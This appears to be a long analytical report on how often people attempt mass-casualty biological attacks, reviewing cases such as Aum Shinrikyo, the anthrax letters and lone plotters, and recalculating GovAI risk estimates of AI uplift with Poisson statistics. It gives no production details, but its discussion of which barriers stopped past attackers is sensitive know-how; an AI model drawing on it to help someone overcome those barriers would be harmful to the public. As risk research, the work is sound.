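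The last column is a judgement, because removing one obstacle may only expose the next. Even if nobody had informed on R.I.S.E., water treatment would still have been an obstacle. Lucey draws on the terrorism scholar James Forest, who separates practical constraints, such as cost and technical difficulty, from strategic ones, which lead a group to decide that such a weapon would not serve its purposes. Better technical help can ease a practical constraint, but it would not have made the Rajneeshees want mass death.

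### Why contagious agents are nearly absent

A disease that spreads from person to person could kill far more people than any of these attacks, yet almost none of the groups worked on one. Neither of the agents that Aum seriously pursued spreads this way, and nor does anthrax, which al-Qaeda pursued. A possible exception is Aum's trip to Zaire in October 1992, which a Senate staff chronology republished by the Federation of American Scientists describes as a mission to obtain the Ebola virus. Nothing suggests that the sect brought any back. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, an article on misinformation about the sect, concludes that all of its biological efforts either failed or never existed, so the Ebola story may reflect the trip's reputation more than Aum's plans.

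The groups left little evidence of why they chose the agents they did. The Rajneeshees wanted to keep voters at home for one election in the county where they lived, and a deadly, contagious disease would have defeated that purpose. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State claimed to fight on behalf of Muslims, whom an epidemic would not have spared. That would have been a good reason to avoid contagious agents, but it is only an inference from their aims, and the simpler explanation is that they used what they thought they could get. Aum chose botulinum toxin after asking which poison was strongest, and there is no sign that contagion influenced the choice.

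R.I.S.E. chose a disease that can spread between people and planned to immunise its own members first. Of the groups here, its founders also came closest to wanting almost everyone dead. One tiny group is very little evidence, but it fits the idea that terrorists with a community to protect or a political aim have a reason to avoid an epidemic, while people who want humanity gone do not. If so, cases like al-Qaeda's are evidence about mass-casualty intent in general, but much weaker evidence about the wish to start an epidemic.

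### Two readings of Aum

Many analysts take Aum as proof that biological weapons are hard to make. Rosenau (2001) argues in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that a group with impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation failed, so mass-casualty bioterrorism must be considerably harder than people had assumed. Bleek goes further and calls the failure overdetermined. Even if Aum had found the right strain, it would probably have struggled to grow it, and if it had grown it, its members would almost certainly have infected themselves before they harmed many others.

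The sarin programme limits this argument, because Aum made a nerve agent and killed people with it under the same leaders and with the same money. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's explanation that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Specialists call this tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Aum is therefore evidence of a high barrier to biological weapons in particular. Bleek himself thinks the sect's troubles owed as much to its bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might bungle less.

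The other, more worrying reading is that Aum had the intent, the money and years of patience, and may have lacked only expertise, which an AI system might supply. Aum's secrecy gives this reading some support. Its leaders would not recruit specialists openly or consult outsiders, so they gave each job to the most qualified member they trusted. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same choice between secrecy and skill, unless a state helps them. A group with a capable AI system that would help it would no longer have to choose, at least where advice was all it needed, because it could get a second opinion without telling anyone about the plot.

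But the leaders already had good advice and ignored some of it. The engineer told Murai that the truck would burn. In April 1994 Tsuchiya objected to what he thought was a mistaken change in how the sect made sarin, and was severely scolded because he ranked below the people who wanted it. Endo's programme continued through three years of failure because of his standing with Asahara. Correct answers from an AI system would have been subject to the same hierarchy. The system also would not have given Endo hands-on skill or made it safe for him to order a dangerous strain.

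The second reading is right that Aum had the intent, but the group lacked more than skill. It also lacked suitable material, sensible management and, in the end, time. Better advice would have helped with skill and perhaps partly with the rest, but we can't tell from a single group how much it would have raised the chance of success.

Aum made at least 30 biological releases, and all of them failed, but they were not independent trials because each campaign repeatedly sprayed the same kind of useless material. If they had been independent, each with a 10% chance of success, 30 failures in a row would happen only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), which would be good evidence that the true chance was lower. It is more reasonable to count two trials, one for each biological agent. Even if each trial had a 50% chance of success, both would fail a quarter of the time. Aum's record is therefore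 consistent with a chance that high, and the belief that the true chance is much lower has to rest on what biologists know about the work.

Aum showed in 1995 that an organisation with scientists and a great deal of money can spend years trying to kill strangers at random. The case doesn't show how common such groups are, because a similar sect that gave up after its first failure might be unknown today. Danzig and colleagues add that someone who had seen only Aum's uranium prospecting would have taken its members for harmless eccentrics.

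Someone working alone would also face different constraints from Aum's. A lone actor is unlikely to have $30 million or a hundred helpers, but he has no followers who might inform on him and no superior who can overrule him when he is right.

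## Lone actors, and whether skill and intent go together

An organisation can get its skill and its intent from different people. In Aum, Asahara wanted to kill, and Tsuchiya, a chemist who took orders, made the sarin. A lone actor needs both skill and intent, so the danger from lone actors depends on how many people have both. Much of the concern about AI and mass-casualty weapons rests on the claim that hardly anyone does, and that an AI system could supply the skill to people who have only the intent.

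Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, writes that only a small percentage of people have the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and that even fewer have both the expertise and the desire. He cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble one well-studied kind of virus, and notes that others might put the number lower. He writes that an AI system as useful as a human expert would give any determined person an expert adviser, and he has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant training. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, and he has since joined the company, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

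The claim's other well-known advocate is Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had been warning about AI and biological weapons for years before he published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026 (Fortune 2026). In that essay he goes further than Karnofsky and suggests that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated", meaning that people with the skill are less likely than others to want to use it. He argues that someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and therefore a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" may want to kill but lacks the skill. A powerful enough AI system would give him a virologist's ability without a virologist's reasons to hold back.

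Karnofsky could be right and Amodei wrong, because skilled attackers would be rare even if skill and the wish to kill were unrelated. If one adult in 10,000 had the skill and one in 10,000 had the wish, only one in 100 million would have both, or about 60 of the world's roughly six billion adults. The rarity of skilled attackers is therefore not evidence that scientific training goes with a weaker wish to kill.

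### What the correlation changes

A forecaster who knows how often skilled people have tried in the past will be tempted to apply the same rate to everyone whom AI makes capable. In the opening example, where AI raised the number of capable people from 100,000 to a million, the growth in successful attacks depended heavily on how often the newcomers tried. Let *r* be the newcomers' attempt rate divided by the rate among people who already had the skill. With nine newcomers for every person who was capable before, and the same chance of success for everyone, the number of successful attacks is multiplied by

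1 + 9*r*

which matches the tenfold growth in the head count only when *r* is 1.

If Amodei is right, *r* is above 1, and AI for novices adds more risk than a head count suggests. If knowledge itself prompts attempts, perhaps because people who work with pathogens are more likely to think of misusing them, *r* is below 1, and AI adds less risk than the head count suggests. Forecasters need *r* only because their evidence about attempts comes largely from people who had some skill. They wouldn't need it if they could count everyone who wants mass death, whatever their training.

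### Ivins and Kaczynski

Amodei treats Bruce Ivins as a rare exception, while Righetti cites him as a reason to think that biologists are more likely than other people to attempt an attack. Ivins had a doctorate in microbiology and worked for decades at the US Army's biodefence institute in Maryland, where he helped develop anthrax vaccines. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Ivins helped the FBI with its investigation before agents suspected him. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the case. The FBI closed its investigation in 2010 after concluding that Ivins had sent the letters and acted alone. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence by itself could not establish where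 the anthrax came from.

Even if Ivins was guilty, he may not have had mass-casualty intent. The letters to news organisations told the reader to take penicillin, and those to the senators said they contained anthrax. A person trying to kill as many people as possible would have no reason to warn them. Investigators thought he wanted to revive support for his troubled vaccine work. Amodei writes that Ivins and the other attackers he names used no contagious agent because they could not make or obtain one. A simpler explanation in Ivins's case is that he used the agent he worked with and an epidemic would not have served his purpose.

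Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", entered Harvard at 16, took a doctorate in mathematics and taught at Berkeley before moving to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted 16 home-made bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. He wanted to bring down industrial society and mostly targeted individuals he associated with it, such as scientists and an airline executive. In 1979, however, he showed that he was willing to kill a planeload of strangers by getting a bomb onto a passenger aircraft. It caught fire but did not bring the plane down. The FBI arrested him only in 1996, after his brother recognised his writing.

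Righetti notes that people cite Kaczynski as someone who might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible in his time. This is speculation, but he fits the description of someone an AI system could help a great deal. He was clever and patient, but his doctorate gave him no special skill with bombs or microbes, and he taught himself to make bombs over many years. He does not clearly fit either type in Amodei's contrast between the stable virologist and the undisciplined loner, and a forecaster who counted only biologists would have missed him.

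### Cologne and Palm Springs

In June 2018 German police arrested Sief Allah H., a Tunisian living in Cologne, who had made ricin in his flat. He had no scientific training and had worked as a street trader and parcel courier. After failing to reach Islamic State territory in Syria, he and his German wife decided to kill as many people as they could in a crowd, using the toxin and a bomb. A foreign intelligence service had noticed his online purchases and alerted the German authorities. The plot harmed nobody. In 2020 a court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in prison and his wife to eight.

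Contacts linked to the Islamic State advised the Cologne plotter online, so he counts as a lone actor only if taking advice is treated as different from taking direction. The advice also makes his case more relevant to AI. Karnofsky thinks an expert might be able to guide a relative novice from a distance, and that an AI system might one day do the same. With his contacts' help, the plotter made ricin despite having no training, but he did not finish a weapon. Ricin is much easier to make than a virus, so the case is weak evidence about what remote advice could achieve with a harder project.

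On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and detonated it. Baumgartner (2025), writing for Lawfare, reports that the explosion injured four people and killed only Bartkus. He had no known scientific training. His father recalled that as a boy he built toy rockets and once burned down the family's house while playing with matches (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

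The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes the bombing to Bartkus's anti-natalism and pro-mortalism, the beliefs that nobody should be born without consenting and that it is best not to exist. Prosecutors allege that Daniel Park, who shared these views, sent him explosive materials and stayed at his home for two weeks. According to records from an AI chat application, Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions three days before Park arrived. Park died in custody in June 2025, before any trial. Nobody has shown that the chatbot made a difference. Bartkus also had a helper, and people built car bombs long before AI.

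Righetti lists anti-natalism among the ideologies that might motivate epidemic terrorism. A pro-mortalist has no community to protect from a disease and might regard everyone's death as a good outcome. But Bartkus attacked a symbolic target on a Saturday, when no patients were inside. He may never have wanted mass casualties, or he may have settled for what he could build. A more capable AI system would probably have led him to attempt a deadlier attack only in the second case, and the public evidence doesn't show which is true.

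Amodei concedes that most violent loners are disturbed and unpredictable, and may lack the patience for a project that takes months even with an AI system guiding them. He considers this the best objection to his own argument. But German prosecutors dated the Cologne plot to autumn 2017 at the latest, more than six months before the arrest, and Bartkus detonated his bomb nearly four months after his chatbot research. Both cases exceeded Righetti's threshold of one month's effort. They show that at least some untrained people can keep going, but two cases can't establish how many give up, because attempts that are abandoned early are seldom recorded.

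Persistence matters more for making viruses than for making bombs. Righetti uses a survey that asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) how likely science and engineering graduates are to succeed at making a virus. Based on the median answers, about 85% of the expected successes come from people who would work at it for at least six months. Righetti nevertheless assumes in his model that biologists and novices are equally persistent, though he acknowledges that biologists might try for longer because they have better reason to expect success. If so, an AI system that gave novices knowledge without making them more persistent would close only part of the gap in success between them and biologists.

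### Lone actors choose simpler plots

People who can't make an ambitious weapon may never try to. In *An Army of One*, Ackerman and Pinson (2014) used START's older data on CBRN plots to compare lone actors and small cells with formal organisations. The lone actors' plots were cruder, smaller and less frequent, and these actors seem largely to have matched their ambitions to their abilities.

Simple plots should also be easier to carry out. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, an account of a talk by Pinson, covers 458 events from 1990 to 2011 and reports that about 51% of those involving lone actors and cells ended in an attack, compared with 42% for organisations. This fits the explanation, but the difference may not be reliable. In Righetti's search of START's later database, only 21 of 82 events by individuals counted as successes, a much lower share than for the database as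 a whole. His search excludes small cells and covers more years, and the two counts may use different definitions of success.

If people scale their plans to their abilities, attack data would understate how much harm they want to cause. A man who wants to kill thousands but can only make a pipe bomb appears in the data only as a pipe bomber. If he became more skilled, he might plan a larger attack. In *Gauging the Threat*, Ackerman and Pinson (2013) warned that the biggest danger could come from lone actors as technology made CBRN agents easier to acquire.

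But simple plots may also reflect modest aims. Pinson found that lone actors often had narrow causes and personal goals, and someone with a grudge against one company has no reason to cause an epidemic. More skill would change little for such people. The data on what lone actors did fit both explanations. Only evidence about what they wanted, such as diaries or messages, could show which explanation is right in each case.

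James Holmes had just left a doctoral programme in neuroscience when he shot dead 12 people in a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012. A notebook used as evidence at his trial shows that he had considered biological weapons but rejected them because they required too much knowledge and equipment. Lists of CBRN attempts leave him out, but his scientific training and intent to kill many people make him close to the kind of person Amodei worries about.

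### Education and competence

Terrorists are often better educated than the people around them, which seems to contradict Amodei. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found far more engineers among violent Islamists than chance would explain. Righetti counts 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half of these people appear to have had a science or engineering degree. His model includes about 20 million such graduates and 200 million other people. If the 13 came from that population, these graduates were about ten times as likely as other people to be among them.

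Amodei answers that a hard task filters out people who lack ability, so those who succeed will be skilled even if skilled people are less inclined to try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skilled people are 5% of a population but only 1% of its 1,000 would-be attackers. If each of the 10 skilled attackers has a 20% chance of success and each of the other 990 has a 0.1% chance, the expected number of successes is 2 for the skilled group and 0.99 for the rest. Skilled people would then account for about two-thirds of the expected successes, even though their share of would-be attackers is only a fifth of their share of the population.

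This explains successful attacks, but Righetti's 13 people include those who pursued an agent and failed. To explain the failures too, Amodei would have to add that unskilled people who want mass death rarely choose biology, as Holmes's notebook and Ackerman and Pinson's findings suggest. That is plausible, and if true, it means that the education of people who sought biological weapons is mostly evidence about who chooses biology and much weaker evidence about who wants to kill.

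Amodei's own evidence is school shootings, which need little skill. He predicts that a substantial number of less able people would turn to more destructive methods if AI removed the skill barrier. Transformer describes the average American mass shooter as a man in his mid-thirties acting alone, with no particular expertise or resources. But most people have no particular expertise, so most shooters would lack it even if skill and intent were unrelated. A proper test would compare how often biologists and other people of the same age and sex commit mass shootings, but mass shootings are so rare that the comparison would rest on very few cases.

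People who have good jobs and have passed careful screening, as airline pilots have, can still commit mass murder. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner flew it into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard, including himself. Righetti compares epidemic terrorism with pilot suicides, among other events, and thinks it is probably more than ten times rarer. The Germanwings case is evidence that some skilled people want to kill many others, but the co-pilot needed only a few minutes alone at the controls, so it isn't evidence that such people would spend a year working towards an attack.

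Evidence on the competence of lone actors is mixed. Righetti cites research that many are incompetent and prone to practical mistakes. In one study, 26% revealed specific intentions beforehand. In another, 21% shared some details of the planned attack, and a third study found some kind of leak in 76% of cases. But a study of American cases found that lone actors went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest, compared with 370 days for groups. Righetti cautions that it is unclear how much illegal work they did in those five years. The most likely explanation is that lone actors are careless but hard to find, because they have no accomplices for the police to watch or recruit as informants.

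### Why GovAI's model assumes the opposite

Righetti's central estimate is that biology PhDs with laboratory experience make 0.3 attempts per million people per year to produce a virus for use as a weapon. He uses 0.03 for science and engineering graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. The estimated rate for the biologists is ten times the rate for the graduates, which makes *r* equal to 0.1.

Righetti gives several reasons. Epidemic terrorism may come to mind more readily for people who study biology, because they know it is possible, and he mentions Ivins here. People are also more likely to start something if they expect it to work. A person who thinks a weapon would take a year and have a 1% chance of success has less reason to begin than one who expects three months and 20%. The experts and superforecasters in his survey thought the gap was even larger, with biology PhDs orders of magnitude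 more likely to try than other people. Righetti gives their answers less weight because some of the rates seemed unreasonably high to him and he suspects some respondents misread the question.

Righetti's assumption and Amodei's can both be true, because Righetti's is about who would try to make a virus and Amodei's is about who wants to kill. For example, if biologists were a third as likely as other graduates to want mass death, but those who wanted it were 30 times as likely to try to make a virus, biologists' attempt rate would be ten times as high, as Righetti assumes. If AI then made a virus seem equally feasible to everyone, only the difference in intent would remain. The other graduates would try three times as often as the biologists, and *r* would rise from 0.1 to 3.

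Righetti allows for a small part of this shift. In his scenario with strong AI help, he doubles the attempt rate for graduates and for everyone else but leaves the biologists' rate unchanged, which raises *r* to 0.2. With nine newcomers for each capable person, attacks would then grow 2.8-fold instead of 1.9-fold. How much attempt rates respond to easier means is a separate question, but a doubling looks cautious if fear of failure is a large part of what now deters graduates.

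The tenfold gap is uncertain. Righetti's range for biology PhDs is 0.03 to 3 attempts per million per year, and its low end equals his central estimate for graduates. The historical support is also thin, because Ivins is the only biologist he names in explaining the gap. Ivins was never convicted, is not suspected of making a virus, and may not have wanted mass casualties. Without him, the higher rate for biologists depends mainly on a reasonable argument about incentives and on survey answers that Righetti discounts.

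## Turning a handful of cases into a rate

Righetti's central attempt rates, 0.3 per million a year for biology PhDs and 0.03 for science and engineering graduates, come from very few cases and a good deal of judgement. The arithmetic itself is simple, because the rate is just attempts divided by person-years. Two attempts in thirty years among 20 million graduates gives

2 ÷ (20 million × 30) = 2 ÷ 600 million ≈ 0.0033 attempts per million person-years

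A threefold error in the person-years distorts the rate as much as a threefold error in the number of attempts. The error in person-years is easier to miss, because people debate each case but usually take the population from a single estimate. Even 600 million person-years is too high if there were fewer graduates thirty years ago than there are now.

The choice of population can change the answer much more than that. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* divides terrorist attacks from 2010 to 2019 by the size of various groups. There was about one attack a year for every 700,000 people in the world, but only one for every 3 million in Western countries. Northern Irish nationalists had the highest rate, about 60 attacks per million people a year. The paper notes that dividing the same attacks by all Irish nationalists would give a lower rate.

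The count and the population also have to cover the same people. Righetti applies his rate of 0.03 only to the 100,000 or so graduates who he thinks could make and use a virus, which gives less than one attempt every 300 years. Applied to all 20 million graduates, the same rate gives 18 attempts in thirty years. The historical count of two covers graduates of every skill level, so the 18 is the figure to compare it with. Either most attempts never came to light, or 0.03 is too high for graduates in general and needs some other justification for those who could make and use a virus.

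### The Poisson model

Even with a perfect record, two attempts could easily have been none or five without any difference in how dangerous the world was. The Poisson model describes how much a count varies by luck when events are rare, independent of one another and equally likely at any time. If the average number of events in a period is *μ*, the chance of seeing exactly *k* of them is

P(*k*) = e^(−*μ*) × *μ*^*k* ÷ *k*!

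If the true average were two attempts per thirty years, about 14% of thirty-year periods would have none and about 5% would have five or more.

A forecaster knows the count and wants the average. The usual 95% interval includes every average that would make the observed count unsurprising. For two attempts in thirty years, it runs from 0.24 to 7.2 attempts per thirty years, or from one every 124 years to one every four. If the true average were 0.24, the chance of seeing two or more attempts would be only 2.5%, as would the chance of seeing two or fewer if it were 7.2. Over 600 million person-years, the interval is 0.0004 to 0.012 attempts per million person-years.

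The top of this interval is thirty times the bottom, and the interval accounts only for chance. It assumes that the two cases belong in the count, that there were no others, and that the rate stayed the same for thirty years.

### When nothing has happened

The same model gives a limit when the count is zero. If the yearly rate is *λ*, the chance of no events in *n* years is e^(−*λn*). Setting this equal to 5% gives

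*λ* = ln(20) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After thirty years without an event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.1 events a year. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing none in thirty years would have been less than 5%. The true rate could be anywhere below the limit, including zero.

As far as anyone knows, no lone actor has ever started an epidemic. If lone actors have had some chance of doing so for 20 years, the limit is 3 ÷ 20, or 15% a year. Righetti's estimate without AI help is 0.15% a year, and it would take 2,000 years without such an epidemic to bring the limit down that far. The absence of one so far is good evidence against expecting one every few years, but it barely helps us judge whether Righetti's figure is ten times too high or too low.

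The rule also works with person-years. If neither of the two graduates in the count could have made a virus, then 100,000 capable graduates went thirty years, or 3 million person-years, without a recorded attempt. The upper limit on their attempt rate is then one per million person-years, more than thirty times the rate Righetti uses.

### GovAI's four estimates

Righetti approaches the attempt rate in four ways, and the details matter because the main text of his GovAI report and its appendix disagree.

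He starts from recorded attempts at CBRN weapons. In the main text he divides two cases among graduates in thirty years by 200 million person-years, which gives 0.01 per million. But 20 million graduates over thirty years make 600 million person-years, so the rate should be 0.0033 per million. In the appendix he does get 0.01, by taking all 13 people who pursued biological agents other than toxins, assuming that half had degrees, and dividing 6.5 by 630 million person-years. Many of those people may never have wanted an epidemic, but he thinks unrecorded attempts roughly offset this and perhaps slightly outweigh it.

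The appendix also gives a rate based on Rose Hadshar's list, about 2.5 relevant cases since 1970, or one per 450 million person-years (0.0022 per million). Her one strong case is Aum Shinrikyo, and her six possible cases include al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and R.I.S.E. This estimate for lone actors therefore relies on organisations, each counted as one person.

For his second estimate, Righetti looks for a more common kind of violence that might be about as frequent as attempts to start an epidemic. He chooses plots to assassinate the US president, of which Wikipedia lists 32 since the Second World War. In the appendix he assumes an average of 175 million American adults over nearly eighty years, or about 14 billion person-years, which gives one plot per 430 million person-years, or 0.0023 per million. The rate in the main text is 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million,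 which is more than thirty times too high. The American adult population accumulates 400 million person-years in little more than two years, so Righetti seems to have written "32 in 400 million" where he meant "one in 400 million".

This slip could have made the estimated risk ten times too high. Righetti's central rate for graduates, 0.03, is almost exactly the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.1, the rates he published for CBRN cases and presidential plots. He may not have calculated it that way, since he describes weighing the evidence by judgement. But the corrected rates, 0.0033 and 0.0023, support a rate near 0.003. Several experts also told him that attempts were plausible "once-in-a-generation" events. If that means one every 25 years, and all of them come from the 20 million graduates, the rate is 0.002. There may still be good reasons for using 0.03, but they have to come from unrecorded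 attempts.

Other violent crimes could serve as the comparison instead of assassination. Using American figures, the appendix gives about 0.08 mass shootings per million adults a year, or 0.015 if only public ones count, and between 0.05 and 0.3 for serial killers. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than any of these. That would put it below 0.0015 per million, yet he uses 0.01 for people without a science degree, perhaps because he worries that databases miss a large share of attempts.

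His third estimate multiplies the number of people with relevant extreme beliefs by the share who act on them. To find how many Americans hold views whose extreme form could justify an epidemic, such as misanthropy, deep ecology or apocalyptic religion, he compared their Reddit communities and search traffic with those of larger movements. This gave about 450,000 people, or 0.2% of adults. Surveys about other causes suggested that 2 to 8% of believers support an extremist version, and he allowed for up to four times as many here. His median is 27,000 extremists. He then assumed that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 of them act violently each year, and that 10 to 50% of those acts are attempts at an epidemic. With values from the middle of these ranges,

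27,000 × 1/60,000 × 1/4 ≈ 0.11 attempts a year

which is close to his median of 0.1. Among 210 million adults, that is 0.0005 per million, with a range from about 0.00002 to 0.01.

The weakest step is estimating the share of people who act, because it depends on what counts as acting. For Americans who support violent jihad, Righetti finds one extremist crime a year per 6,300 supporters but only one terrorist killing per 115,500. For radical British environmentalists, the figures are one criminal charge per 828 and one killing per 4.5 million. Months of work on a weapon meant to kill thousands surely has more in common with the killings than with lesser crimes. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* reports that Americans on the right who think political violence is sometimes justified commit fewer than one attack per million people a year, and those on the left fewer than 0.1. Both rates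 are below the bottom of Righetti's range. He still treats his result as a lower bound because it covers only three ideologies and leaves out people who have none.

The last of his estimates comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to Righetti, who helped run the survey, participants estimated what share of various groups would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create a weapon that spreads between people and could kill more than 10,000. The central answers were about 10 per million for people with expertise and 0.1 per million for people without. Many answers ran as high as 100 per million, and two participants said 1,000 per million.

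At 100 attempts per million people a year, the 150,000 biology PhDs in Righetti's model would make 15 attempts a year and the 20 million graduates would make 2,000. Even the central answer for experts means 1.5 attempts a year by biology PhDs. On Righetti's own figures, such a person has about a 20% chance of making the virus, a 65% chance of overcoming the practical obstacles and a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic. With 1.5 attempts a year, the yearly risk from biology PhDs alone is almost 4%. Yet the median expert in the survey put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. Righetti counts epidemics from 10,000 deaths upwards, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. People seem to give much larger numbers when asked about a tiny share of a population than when asked about the result.

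The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial better than specialists in biosecurity or virology did, which is some evidence for trusting their answers more. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their answers moved closer together. But the trial measured skill, and no experiment can show how often people try to cause an epidemic, so forecasters can agree on a wrong attempt rate and never find out.

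| Basis of the estimate | Rate in the main text, per million person-years | Rate from the appendix or recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN cases, graduates | 0.01 | 0.0033 with two cases, 0.01 with 6.5 |
| Plots against US presidents | 0.1 | 0.0023 |
| Extreme beliefs | Above 0.00002 to 0.01 | 0.0005 (median) |
| Survey, graduates | Below 0.01 to 100 | 0.1 (people without expertise) |
| Survey, biology PhDs | Below 1 to 100 | 10 (people with expertise) |

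In the appendix, Righetti averages the evidence from incidents and beliefs and concludes that about one person in a billion makes a serious attempt each year (0.001 per million). The main text uses ten times that rate for ordinary people and thirty times that rate for graduates. The appendix may reflect an earlier stage of his thinking, but the main-text rates are at the high end of his own calculations.

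### Pilots and pathogen workers

Another approach is to look at people who can already kill many others and ask how often they do it. Airline pilots are the obvious example. Righetti takes from Wikipedia six cases between 1970 and 2024 in which commercial pilots deliberately crashed or tried to crash with other people aboard, leaving out some suspected ones. With about 333,000 commercial airline pilots over 55 years,

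6 ÷ (333,000 × 55) ≈ 6 ÷ 18.3 million ≈ 0.33 per million pilot-years

The Poisson interval for six events is 2.2 to 13.1, so chance alone leaves the rate uncertain, from 0.12 to 0.71. The denominator is also doubtful, because 333,000 is a recent figure and there were far fewer airline pilots in 1970. If the average over the period was half the recent figure, the rate doubles to 0.66.

Righetti puts epidemic terrorism at less than a tenth of this rate, partly because crashing an aircraft takes far less effort. Yet his central rate for biology PhDs is 0.3, which is oddly close to the rate for pilots. That figure makes sense only if biologists are about ten times as likely as other people to attempt an epidemic, and this happens to offset the difference in difficulty.

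The pilots may not have wanted mass death. *On doctors' accountability and flight deck safety* treats such crashes as extended suicide or as homicide-suicide, a crime whose victims are usually relatives or close acquaintances and rarely strangers. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* describes nine American pilots who killed themselves by crashing aircraft over seven years. Only one passenger died with them, so most suicidal pilots do not kill a planeload of people. Those who do may just be using the aircraft they fly at work, in which case 0.33 would be a rate for suicide by people indifferent to their passengers. But airlines and doctors screen pilots, and a second person in the cockpit may prevent some crashes, so the rate for unscreened people acting alone could be higher.

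People who work with dangerous pathogens are a closer comparison, but there are far fewer of them. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates American laboratories that hold such pathogens and toxins, had 8,902 people approved for access at the end of 2024. Bruce Ivins, who was suspected of sending the anthrax letters of 2001, also worked with dangerous pathogens. The programme reports no illness or death among the public from work in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003, which suggests but does not prove that no approved worker has carried out a successful attack. Applying the 2024 headcount to every year gives very different attack rates depending on the period chosen.

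| Period | Person-years | Suspected attacks | Attacks per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2024 | 196,000 | 0 | At most 15 |
| 2001–2024 | 214,000 | 1 | 4.7 (0.12 to 26) |
| 1975–2024 | 445,000 | 1 | 2.2 (0.06 to 13) |

Starting the count in 2001 biases the estimate upward, because the only reason to choose that year is that the attack happened then. Starting in 1975 avoids this, but the number of workers before 2003 is a guess. Either way, the estimate is several times Righetti's rate for biology PhDs of 0.3 per million per year, though the intervals easily include his rate. In a group of about 9,000 people, that rate would produce one attack every 370 years on average, so even one case would make the group look dangerous.

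The people in the comparison also differ from the people in the forecast. Approved workers include those who handle only plant or animal diseases. The FBI now checks their records, but the checks excluded only 18 people in 2024, seven of them because of their immigration status. A records check also won't find a first-time offender who has told nobody of his plans. Ivins's guilt and aims are in doubt. If his case doesn't count as an attempt at mass murder, the table has no events, and the 1975–2024 period gives an upper limit of 6.7 per million. That limit is compatible with every rate Righetti considers plausible for biologists.

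### Missing attempts and waves

The interval for two graduates in thirty years, 0.0004 to 0.012 per million, assumed a complete record. If as many attempts are missing from the record as some experts believe are missing for ricin, the true number is thirty times as high. The central rate would then rise from 0.0033 to 0.1 per million, and the top of the interval to 0.36. The full range would run from 0.0004 with no undercount to 0.36 with a thirtyfold undercount, a factor of about 900.

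That is too pessimistic, because it combines the worst luck with the worst record-keeping. Suppose instead that the undercount is independent of luck and that a forecaster is 95% sure it is a factor of between one and thirty, with a geometric midpoint of about 5.5. Because independent errors partly offset each other, two thirtyfold ranges combine into one of roughly 30^√2, or 120-fold. The attempt rate for graduates would then lie between about 0.001 and 0.13 per million. Righetti's range, 0.003 to 0.3, is about as wide but higher. A longer record would reduce the uncertainty due to luck, but not the uncertainty due to missing attempts.

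The Poisson model also assumes that one attempt does not make another more likely. Terrorism often comes in waves, whatever the cause. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* found that an American pilot's fatal crash was 3.68 times as likely to be a suicide in the first year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but by the third year the ratio was close to one. The first-year increase was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because only four suicides occurred that year.

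A chance increase in a small number of cases is also easy to mistake for a trend. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* reports that suicides accounted for six of 1,292 fatal American air accidents (0.46%) in the five years before the Germanwings crash and three of 454 (0.66%) in the two years after it. But if the underlying rate had stayed the same, at least three of the nine suicides would still have fallen in the later period about 43% of the time.

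A quiet record is less reassuring if attempts really do come in waves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year has a 2% chance of five attempts and otherwise has none. The long-run average is 0.1 attempts a year. If attempts at that rate were independent, a thirty-year record would be empty only 5% of the time, which is why the rule for zero events gives 0.1 as the upper limit. With waves, the record is empty if no wave falls within it, which has a probability of 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. A forecaster who saw thirty quiet years and ruled out any rate above 0.1 would be far too confident.

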